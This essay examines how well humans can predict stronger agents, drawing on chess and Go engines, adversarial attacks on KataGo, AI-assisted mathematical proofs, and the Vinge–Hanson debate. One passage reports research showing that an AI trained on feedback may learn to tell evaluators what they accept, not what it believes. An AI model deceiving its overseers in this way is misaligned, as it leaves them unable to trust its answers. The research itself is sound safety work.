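Israeli and Goldenfeld experimented with cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a long row is either 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and the rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. To coarse-grain a rule, they grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and searched for a new rule that would correctly update the symbols without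 access to the cells. Running the original automaton and then coarse-graining the result had to give the same answer as coarse-graining first and then running the simpler automaton.

The cellular automaton rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Suppose its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block is marked 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a 1 survives only if both its neighbours are also 1. Every unbroken stretch of 1s therefore loses one block from each end at each step. A stretch of 100 blocks marked 1, bounded by 0s, will be gone after 50 steps of rule 128, or 150 steps of rule 146. A forecaster can predict this without knowing what any single cell will do in the meantime.

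Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They could not say whether they had failed with the other 16 because they lacked computing power or for some deeper reason. In a later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argued that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale.

A coarse forecast may still be useless. Rule 110 is irreducible because it can carry out any computation that a computer can, though no one has proved the same of rule 146. The simplest forecast found for rule 110 is that the pattern 01010 will never appear after the start. *Setting the demons loose*, a philosophical paper, also denies that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability, but an irreducible system may still allow no forecast worth making.

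"Who will win?" is also a coarse question about a chess game, since it leaves out the moves. Knowing that Deep Blue is strong helps predict the winner because Deep Blue chooses its moves only to win. The same knowledge doesn't help with most other coarse questions, such as how many pawns will be left at the end or which square the losing king will be on.

### What a forecast of the outcome needs

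Someone else in the discussion of *Belief in Intelligence* thought there was nothing strange about predicting a result without the steps, since every thermostat allows it. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can forecast the room's temperature far ahead without knowing when the heating will come on. That timing depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, and it varies to keep the temperature steady.

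A thermostat gives the same result as Kasparov in the randomization test. If the heating went on and off at random, as often as you expected but regardless of the temperature, the room would soon be too hot or too cold. So predictable results from unpredictable actions are a sign that something is steering towards a target, but they don't show that it is intelligent, let alone more intelligent than the observer.

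To predict the outcome an agent will bring about, you have to know its goal. If Kasparov had secretly agreed to lose, knowing his strength would lead you to predict the wrong winner.

The agent also needs enough skill to overcome obstacles, including a bad start. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* mentions that the chess engine Komodo beat the top grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 after starting two pawns down, but no engine can win with only a king. Similarly, the visitor can ignore where his drive begins only because every part of the city has a road to the airport. A general record of success can also mislead, since amateurs have beaten otherwise superhuman Go programs with strategies that would fail against a decent human player.

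Skill must also decide the result. The best gambler in the world can't make a fair roulette wheel predictable. Where both luck and skill matter, forecasts improve over many rounds because the luck averages out. A card player who wins 52 percent of hands is barely the favourite to win the next one, but she has about an 89 percent chance of winning most of the next 1,000 and is almost certain to win most of the next 10,000.

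Finally, the agent's beliefs have to be accurate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a drone that delivers pizza. If its map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic, which an observer who knew only its goal would not have expected. The visitor allowed for this when he assumed that his friend knew the city.

### Reading beliefs from behaviour

The rules of chess give both sides their goal, but elsewhere observers often have to infer what an agent wants and believes from what it does. Arbital suggests that if an agent's past actions have had an easily described consequence, that may be its goal, and its future actions may have similar consequences. Even without knowing the goal, people who found an alien machine could recognize metal pipes or superconducting cables as good solutions to engineering problems. This relies on instrumental convergence,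 the tendency of agents with different final goals to use the same means.

Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind asked how far such inferences can go in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume the following:

- The AI behaves as if guided by a model of what causes what.
- It chooses the action that, according to this model, will serve its goal best on average.
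- The model is right about the effects of each action in the environment where the observer has watched the AI. They call such an AI "grounded".
- The observer can see how well each action served the goal.

An AI is weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one action because some other action is better under every model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action but one.

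Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure is naturally at a certain level in 40 percent of patients. Treatment A works for all of these patients, and B works for half. Then doctors start giving everyone another drug that holds blood pressure at that level. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will now prefer.

For 40 of every 100 patients nothing has changed, so A helps all 40 and B helps 20, a lead of 20 for A. The observer has never seen either treatment used on the other 60 at their new blood pressure. The AI might believe that A works for all 60 and B for none, or the reverse, so it could put A's overall lead anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 to 20 + 60 = +80. Because this range includes values on both sides of zero, the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment, and the AI is not even weakly predictable.

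If 80 of the 100 patients had naturally had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, A's lead among them would be 40. The remaining 20 patients could shift it by at most 20 either way, so the range would be +20 to +60 and the observer could rule out B. So an observer can predict an AI better when the new situation is close to cases she has already seen. Watching the AI in several environments also helps.

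Bellot and his colleagues also relaxed their assumptions:

| What the observer assumes | Possible lead of A per 100 patients, in the AI's view |
|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the observed facts and its goal is known | −40 to +80 |
| The AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong | −55 to +88 |
| The AI has a substitute goal, which it meets in at least 90 percent of the cases where the known goal is met | −64 to +82 |
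| The substitute goal may have no connection with the known one | −100 to +100 |

Someone who had never watched the AI would have to allow for any lead from −100 to +100. Observing its behaviour therefore doesn't help predict its choice if the observer knows nothing about how its real goal relates to the apparent one. A superhuman agent that understood its environment better could be easier to predict than a confused one, because the observer would have to allow for fewer of the agent's false beliefs.

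### When the goal itself is in doubt

Two agents with different goals can behave identically until circumstances change. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that learns to answer questions about the weather from a station's measurements. It might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer its evaluators would accept. Both approaches give the same answers as long as the evaluators judge every answer correctly. The answers can differ when someone asks about sunshine, which the station doesn't measure. Friedl and colleagues prove that training based only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect.

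*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which experiments could identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything and be able to design test environments, and the agent must pursue its goal perfectly in all of them. Agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Researchers can still measure what an agent pursues in an unfamiliar setting. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers trained agents a choice of two objects and counts how often they pick each.

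Some goals are nevertheless easy to infer from behaviour. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, had a small language model play 36 characters in a simple grid world. Each character combined one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "Lawful Good" or "Chaotic Evil". Other programs tried to identify the characters from over a million steps of behaviour. They identified the motive correctly 98 to 100 percent of the time, but the best identified the moral outlook only 34 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random guessing.

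The motives were easier because each led to a distinctive pattern of action, such as collecting whatever was valuable. But a character that helped a stranger might have been kind or might have expected a favour in return. The language model also didn't always behave as its assigned character would. One Chaotic Evil character, offered power over helpless prisoners, reported the abuse to the authorities, probably because the model's makers had trained it to be harmless. An observer who knew that character's assigned values exactly could still have failed to predict what it did.

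## What do chess, Go and machine-made mathematics show?

The copying argument implies that a club player trying to guess an engine's moves would be wrong at least about once a game. Records of online chess make it possible to measure how often players actually guess wrong.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often various chess programs chose the move a human had played. They used games from Lichess, where people had by then played more than a billion, sorted the players into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each band. They excluded the first ten half-moves, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per band.

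The figures on how well programs predict people can also be used to measure how well people predict programs. A player asked to name Stockfish's next move can do little better than name the move he would play himself, as Yudkowsky did for Kasparov. His success rate is then how often he and Stockfish choose the same move.

| Who chooses the move | Agreement with Stockfish searching 15 half-moves ahead |
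|---|---|
| Humans rated about 1100 | about 36% |
| Humans rated about 1900 | 41% |
| Stockfish searching 1 half-move ahead | 45% |
| Stockfish searching 11 half-moves ahead | 69% |
| Strongest version of Leela tested | 47% |

A player rated 1900 would therefore miss about 59 percent of Stockfish's moves, or roughly 24 in a 40-move game, far more than the logical minimum of one. He might do better with an hour to think, since these people were playing fast games and trying to win, not to guess Stockfish's moves.

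These figures depend surprisingly little on strength. By Elo's formula, a player rated 1900 should take about 99 percent of the points from one rated 1100, yet the stronger player agrees with Stockfish only 5 percentage points more often. Leela is an open-source program built on the design of AlphaZero, which taught itself superhuman chess. Even Leela's strongest version agreed with Stockfish in fewer than half the positions. When the two programs choose different moves, both may be good, just as two grandmasters may prefer different openings. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence fits this evidence badly.

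Agreement with an engine is still regular enough to be useful. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan looks for chess cheats partly by checking whether a player's moves are too similar to a program's. In *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, Regan (2015) distinguishes assessing how well people did from predicting how well they will do, and says that catching cheats requires both.

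### Predicting weaker players

Stockfish and Leela play chess far better than people do, but in the 2020 tests they predicted fewer than half of human moves. Stockfish predicted at most 41 percent and Leela at most 46 percent. The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted best for players of almost every level. Chess sites weaken engines by limiting how far ahead they search, and these versions lose more often, but they don't make the mistakes people make.

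McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did better with Maia, a program that uses Leela's kind of neural network but learned from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating band. The versions they reported in detail reached a peak accuracy of 51 to 53 percent, each on players near the level it had learned from. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 version predicting players rated 1100, reached 46 percent, as high as any Stockfish or Leela score within those bands.

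Maia chose its moves without looking ahead. Adding search made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points, because search finds better moves that an ordinary player often doesn't make. So greater strength alone doesn't let one agent predict another. Maia had relevant evidence about people that Stockfish lacked.

These results are old, and newer work has followed. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model trained on 169 million games. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still uses Maia as its baseline and reports a 25 percent improvement from a method designed to represent how players think.

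### Judging stronger players

Judging a move is easier than predicting it, because the judge has already seen the move. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used a chess program called Crafty to compare fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. Crafty's rating was about 2620, lower than that of many of the players it evaluated. For each position, Guid and Bratko compared Crafty's evaluations of the champion's move and of its own preferred move. They ranked the champions by the average difference, with the smallest ranked best. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first.

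Readers objected that a weak chess program should not be used to rank stronger players. Guid, Perez and Bratko responded in 2008 by testing even weaker versions of the program, Crafty, with its search limited to depths from 2 to 12 half-moves. They drew 100 random samples of 500 positions each, and Capablanca had the best score in 95 percent of the combinations of sample and depth.

Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* later tried three programs stronger than Crafty, and all three ranked Capablanca above Max Euwe and Euwe above Steinitz at every search depth. The strongest, Rybka 3, then rated all fourteen champions, and its ranking was much like Crafty's. However, Rybka 3 usually placed Kasparov above Anatoly Karpov, whereas Crafty had always placed Karpov higher. The two players' scores under Rybka 3 were close. Bobby Fischer also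 did a good deal better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty.

Averaging explains how a poor judge can produce a sensible ranking. Suppose Crafty's error on a single move is typically half a pawn, and the errors on different moves are independent. The typical error in an average over n moves is then

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which for 500 moves is about 0.02 pawns. That is good enough to separate two champions whose true averages differ by 0.1, even though any single verdict may be nonsense.

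Errors that favour one style of play do not average out. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that a quiet player will score better than one who seeks difficult positions, because quiet positions offer fewer chances to go wrong. Guid and Bratko accept this about Capablanca, whose games tended to be simple. The same critique says that Crafty's ability to rank stronger players is "counterintuitive and needs to be justified". The later tests offer some justification, but they compare programs with other programs of broadly similar design. They show that the ranking is stable, but not that it is right.

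### Moves 37 and 78

The best-known example of a machine surprising experts comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of his generation, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players conventionally favoured the third or fourth. Professional commentators at first suspected a mistake, but the stone turned out to be well placed, and AlphaGo won the game.

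AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it could estimate how likely a human was to play any given move. For move 37, its estimate was about one in 10,000, a surprisal of 13.3 bits. That estimate didn't measure the move's strength, and AlphaGo still played the move because its own search rated it highly.

Three days later, it was Lee who played the unexpected move. He was losing the fourth game when he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's on move 78. AlphaGo had given that move a chance of about one in 10,000 too. It replied badly on move 79, but its estimate of its own chance of winning was still around 70 percent and didn't collapse until about move 87. Lee won the game, although later analysis suggests that the wedge would have failed against the best reply.

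The copying argument allows for this, since it doesn't promise that the stronger player will foresee everything the weaker one does.

### When "it will win" is wrong

AlphaGo lost one of five games. KataGo, a later open-source program that was far stronger than any human by 2022, lost almost every game to an opponent that was very bad at Go. A team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave had trained that opponent solely to beat KataGo. It could play as many games as it needed against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could consult the copy's neural network when choosing its moves.

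The first version won by luring KataGo into ending the game too early under the scoring rules that computers use, and Go players complained that this was a technicality. That objection did not apply to the next version. It let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of its own, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

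Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur who worked with the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program in early 2023 without computer help during play.

Elo's formula can't describe this situation. A score of 97 percent corresponds to a rating gap of

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.97}{0.03} \approx 604$$

so the attacker should be rated about 600 points above KataGo. But KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker. Each of the three would have to be rated above the next, all the way round the circle, and no set of numbers does that.

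The forecast that KataGo would win was very reliable against the opponents it had met so far, but it failed badly against an opponent that had studied KataGo. Pelrine still could not have predicted where KataGo would play in an ordinary position. He only had to know how it would go wrong in one unusual kind of position, where it was very predictable.

KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence, a second that trained attackers and defenders against each other for nine rounds, and a third that used a new program with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but newly trained attackers won 91, 81 and 78 percent of their games against the three, respectively. Confirming that a program resists a known attack is much easier than establishing that no other attack would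 work.

### A counterexample anyone can check

The difference between foreseeing and checking is clearer in mathematics than in games. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician and broadcaster Yates (2026) suggests that mathematics may have had its own move 37 in November 2026. An earlier result, from July, is easier to follow.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use only polynomials to turn one list of n numbers into another. At each point, the map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squashes space. Where it is not zero, nearby points land in different places. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then no two points, however far apart, land in the same place, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

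On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it, and another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The three components of the map are

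$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient school pupil could check this by hand.

Finding the map is much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The largest power in the map is seven, so its Jacobian determinant could contain some 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. A general map of this size consists of three polynomials with 120 adjustable coefficients each, or only 360 in total. Tao concluded that nobody was likely to have found the example by brute force.

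Mathematicians had a geometric explanation within about a day. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes to the linear factor, so three points land in the same place. A small change in the factors cannot swap one root for another, so nearby points land in different places. The explanation also requires that the pairs of factors, suitably restricted, form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verified this by calculation. He called it a miracle and had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

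*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, tries a simpler explanation, which shows why certain combinations of variables appear in the formula but not why they have those coefficients. Tao's approach does recover the coefficients. So people could check the answer at once and largely explain it a day later, but that is quite different from being able to come up with it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

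The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, puts the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth formula. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

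Nobody had read it when experts declared it correct a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier, says what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is that same statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
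- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept every step.

Crafty needed many positions before its errors averaged out. A proof checker avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules to each step, without assessing whether the step is clever. Human judgement matters mainly in the first check, because a perfect proof of the wrong statement would pass all the others.

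An ordinary written proof is harder to assess. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared online. Torres (2026) records in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

Understanding the proof took longer than checking it. Rubinstein ran his own checks, which passed on 21 November (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The next day he posted a 265-page guide for human readers, written with three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify his argument massively, "likely immediately", though he didn't know what the simplification would be. By 25 November there was a version with 76,000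 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

### Did anyone foresee the routes?

Specialists did sometimes foresee how a proof would work. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a proof, also made with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Starting from a smooth flow with no outside force, the equations can produce infinite values in a finite time. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that the proof followed one of the expected paths, though someone still had to carry out the plan. The proof uses a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

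The Riemann proof was less expected. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March 2026 Tao said such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, five weeks before the proof, Tao said on a podcast that AI still couldn't touch the problem and suggested that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

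Tao's predicted date was badly wrong, but he may have been half right about the method. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador sorted its steps into 35 fields he had defined. The steps fell into 12 of them, and 29 percent of the links between steps crossed from one field to another. Both figures were higher than for the other four proofs he examined. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because Zador is a neuroscientist, not a mathematician, and he sorted the steps automatically.

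He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search. Alpöge's own account, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), doesn't sound much like brute force. The proof grew out of an argument by Stepanov that settles a parallel question, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "began to leave me in awe".

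One step in the argument particularly surprised Alpöge. The argument chains together many theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but he added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

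So the human who knew the work best foresaw its general direction but not a decisive step, which looked inevitable to him as soon as he saw it. Forecasters further from the work had even less information. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so anyone who tried to describe the route in the summer would not have known the result it started from.

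### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of events

Forecasters have often done better at predicting how capable machines will be than at predicting what those machines will do, though their dates are unreliable. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won, 4½ points to 1½. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, recalls a more successful forecast. In 1990 Feng-hsiung Hsu, later a designer of Deep Blue, and his colleagues calculated that a machine examining a billion positions a second would reach an Elo rating of about 3400.

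In his earlier lecture, in May 2015, Regan reported that chess programs had reached 3380 on one rating list. Better search methods had let them do this on desktop computers that examined far fewer than a billion positions a second. The forecast was close on the level, as far as ratings from separate pools can be compared, but wrong about what reaching it would require. In the same lecture, Regan wondered whether computers were "knocking on door at Go". AlphaGo beat Lee ten months later, but Regan's question would not have helped anyone guess move 37.

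Forecasters also misjudged when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved. Mowshowitz reports that just before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. He adds that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Claude also missed it, giving a probability of 0.05 percent, or 11 bits of surprisal, when asked about a 40-day window. A single miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since one in 2,000 events given those odds should happen. But Claude had also said that any figure above 0.5 percent would be "badly miscalibrated", and it later conceded that it should have treated the question itself as a clue.

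A date for one famous theorem is a forecast about a particular event, even if many people contribute to it. It is easier to forecast a group of events. Suppose there are 20 famous open problems and each has a 5 percent chance of falling to AI within a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one falls is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A forecaster could then be fairly confident of a famous result that year and still think each particular result very unlikely.

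Real problems are not independent, because a method or a more capable model that solves one may help with the rest. Traders on prediction markets seem to have reasoned this way after the Riemann proof. One of the remaining problems, P versus NP, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Within about a week, traders raised the odds of it being resolved before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50. Mowshowitz considered that an overreaction, but he also thought the original 5 percent was too low.

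## Would superhuman minds be beyond human understanding?

Mathematicians could largely explain the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture within about a day of seeing it, but Vinge thought a superhuman mind would do things that nobody could explain to a human at all. People might watch it work and study its reasons for years without understanding them. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a conversation from March 2008 in which Vinge gave his favourite illustration, that a goldfish could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon. He thought humans would be in much the same position towards anything smarter than themselves.

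The most thorough criticism of this comparison had come ten years earlier, when Hanson, an economist, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity. Thirteen did; Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were among those who did not. Vinge answered the comments, and the debate continued for two weeks in September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Hanson's own comment, one of the thirteen, contains the main argument against the goldfish comparison.

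### What a goldfish lacks

The analogy assumes that minds can be ranked, and that each is unable to understand any mind a few levels above it. Hanson doubted that there was such a ranking. He argued that whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, so on this view a goldfish doesn't understand other goldfish either. We therefore can't infer from its failure to understand humans whether a mind that can think abstractly could understand a better one.

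Hanson pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems and restricted ones. A pocket calculator limited to arithmetic can never play chess, however fast it runs, but a slow computer with enough memory eventually can, because it can run any program. Hanson drew a similar line between humans and other animals, which have impressive skills but can barely abstract from their experience or pass it on. The computers of 1998 were general but had few useful skills. Humans had both generality and useful skills, and he thought this combination explained their success.

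He may have overstated the power of generality. He wrote that even some "really stupid" computer programs could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail, and that CYC, a large database of common-sense facts, needed less detail than most. CYC can store a statement and draw conclusions from it. Hardly anything is incomprehensible by that standard, but Vinge feared that people would lose a much fuller kind of understanding.

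Hanson's point about groups is stronger. One person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that none of their members understands alone. He had made the point more boldly in *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998), a July message to the same list, where he wrote that with enough people and time, "we can compute and understand just about anything important". He admitted there that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him. He also thought that the sciences of mind could already describe a wide variety of possible minds, and he found it hard to believe that this variety would include none of the important ones.

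He was answering Damien Sullivan, who suspected a contradiction in the idea of an incomprehensible machine. People who expect to build a superintelligence on a computer usually rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealized computer can carry out any definite procedure. Yet they imagine a result beyond anything such a computer could do. Sullivan's objection works against the belief in a machine that transcends computation, but not against the more modest fear that an ordinary computation could be far too long for anyone to follow.

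*Re: The Singularity*, another message from that July, predicts that superintelligences will be bigger and faster but understandable in principle, and eventually in detail. It accepts that the detailed understanding might take so long that it would be out of date when it came, as if an old 8086 chip were trying to crack codes that a much later chip generated and changed every day. The message still counts this as understanding. A historian would probably agree, but someone who had to act on the understanding before it went out of date would not.

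Hanson concluded that there was no wall across the future and that human vision just "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". In this image, prediction gets harder the further ahead people look, but better methods help, whereas a wall would stop everyone at the same point whatever methods they used.

### Vinge's answer

Vinge noticed that Hanson's contributors were unusual critics. People in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. Most of Hanson's contributors accepted that this was possible but doubted that superhumans would be unknowable.

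Vinge fairly summarized Hanson's case as the view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He conceded that he had no "killer argument" against it, only an intuition and some points supporting that intuition. He apologized that several of these points depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on analogies with distributed systems, in which a program runs as many processes on many machines.

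The assumption matters because people understand one another partly by treating each person as a single self with fairly stable aims. On the mailing list, Vinge imagined a distributed system in which some of the shifting processes were each as powerful as a human mind. He expected this to do "weird things" to the notion of a lasting self. If parts of a mind split off and merge every few minutes, questions like "What does it want?" may have no settled answer. This is a reason to expect some human concepts to fail, but not yet a reason to think that humans couldn't invent better ones, as they have for electrons, stock markets and other things that don't behave like people.

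His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was ready to defend only the milder one, that superhuman progress would be harder to understand than any before it. Over the previous five or ten years he had also moved towards "a more level-headed view", similar to Hanson's.

On that view, Vinge suggested, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no more intelligent than a human. A vast number of unconscious processes would collect and compare information, and the conscious part would make decisions based on the results. Vinge borrowed this structure from Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which explains a mind as a collection of simpler agents. Such a mind would be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Humans already depend on unconscious processes they can't inspect, and Vinge found it amusing that people cite some of these, such as creativity, as what sets them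 apart from machines.

Such a creature would be easy to understand in one respect, because it could say what it had decided and what it hoped to achieve. But if someone asked why it believed a certain plan would work, it might not know the reasons itself, like a chess master who can only say that a move feels right.

Sullivan replied in September that this had already happened. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or the program Excel, and he said that a chief executive with an ordinary mind makes decisions that draw on more processing than any individual could do. Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, thought the world had already become confusing for most people. Sullivan's examples show what groups can do, but they rely on work that can be divided. Engineers can split a 747 into wings, engines and wiring, each simple enough for somebody to understand. An intuition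 that rests on millions of faint clues may not divide up like that.

After reading the replies, Hanson said Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he didn't literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", and he granted that future technology might allow styles of thought radically different from human ones. The two men ended up defending similar positions, and Vinge held the strong claim only as an intuition.

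In the 2008 conversation with Orban, Vinge still placed himself "probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, but added that this might be a moot point if humans became smarter along the way. He recalled meeting the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1982, who agreed with everything he said except the word "singularity". Moravec intended to take part in the change, "to ride that curve", and expected to find it quite clear what was going on.

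Vinge had accepted part of this on the mailing list in 1998, agreeing that someone who became superhuman would see a horizon rather than a singularity. But he doubted that "someone" would still be the right word. When a four-cell embryo grows into a child, one could say that the embryo has been enhanced, but nobody would say that it now understands arithmetic. If Moravec changed that much, his successor's ability to understand everything would be no evidence that Moravec himself could have understood it.

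Vinge gave a more everyday version in *time will tell*, an undated interview by Marshall. He said that people who enhanced their own intelligence might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that seemed as obvious as balancing a cheque book had a few weeks before. If the superhumans were pure machines, he thought there would probably be breakthroughs that "no ordinary human understood". He also thought it plausible that such minds would run "a very visible human affairs department". This possibility also weakens the goldfish analogy, because humans might understand a good deal more of a superhuman mind if it tried to teach them, while even a patient explanation would not help a goldfish.

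### What insects get right

In the mailing-list debate, the programmer Hal Finney took a different approach to the usual analogy that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects. Insects probably don't understand anything in the human sense, so it is hardly informative that they don't understand people. But they do have a working model of the world built into their behaviour, and Finney argued that to learn anything about humans from the analogy, one has to check how well that model works when insects deal with people.

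Animals far less intelligent than humans cope with them fairly well. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, some of whom would have tried to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off human beings for a very long time. None of these animals predicts much about people, but they get the few things they need roughly right. Finney concluded that even if humans are like ants beside a superhuman mind, they may still predict some aspects of its behaviour.

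Finney's conclusion is sound, but his examples make insects seem more capable than they are. A cockroach's habits suit kitchens because countless cockroaches with worse habits died, and humanity may not get many attempts. An insect's model of people also fails without warning, since nothing in a fly's experience of dodging hands would lead it to suspect insecticide. Finney's insects can predict people who act as other large animals do, but they are helpless against methods that only humans have.

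In a 1998 comment, Bostrom wrote that humans might know in the abstract that a future world was full of intense pleasure, yet be unable to imagine what the pleasure felt like. He accepted that posthumans could in this sense be as mysterious to humans as humans are to goldfish, but denied that this would prevent useful forecasts about them.

### Are humans universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) turns Hanson's remark about generality into a full argument. He begins with systems that become universal after a small change. A script with a separate sign for each word needs a new sign whenever someone coins a word, while an alphabet of two or three dozen letters can spell every word, including ones not yet coined. Computers made the same jump, since a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

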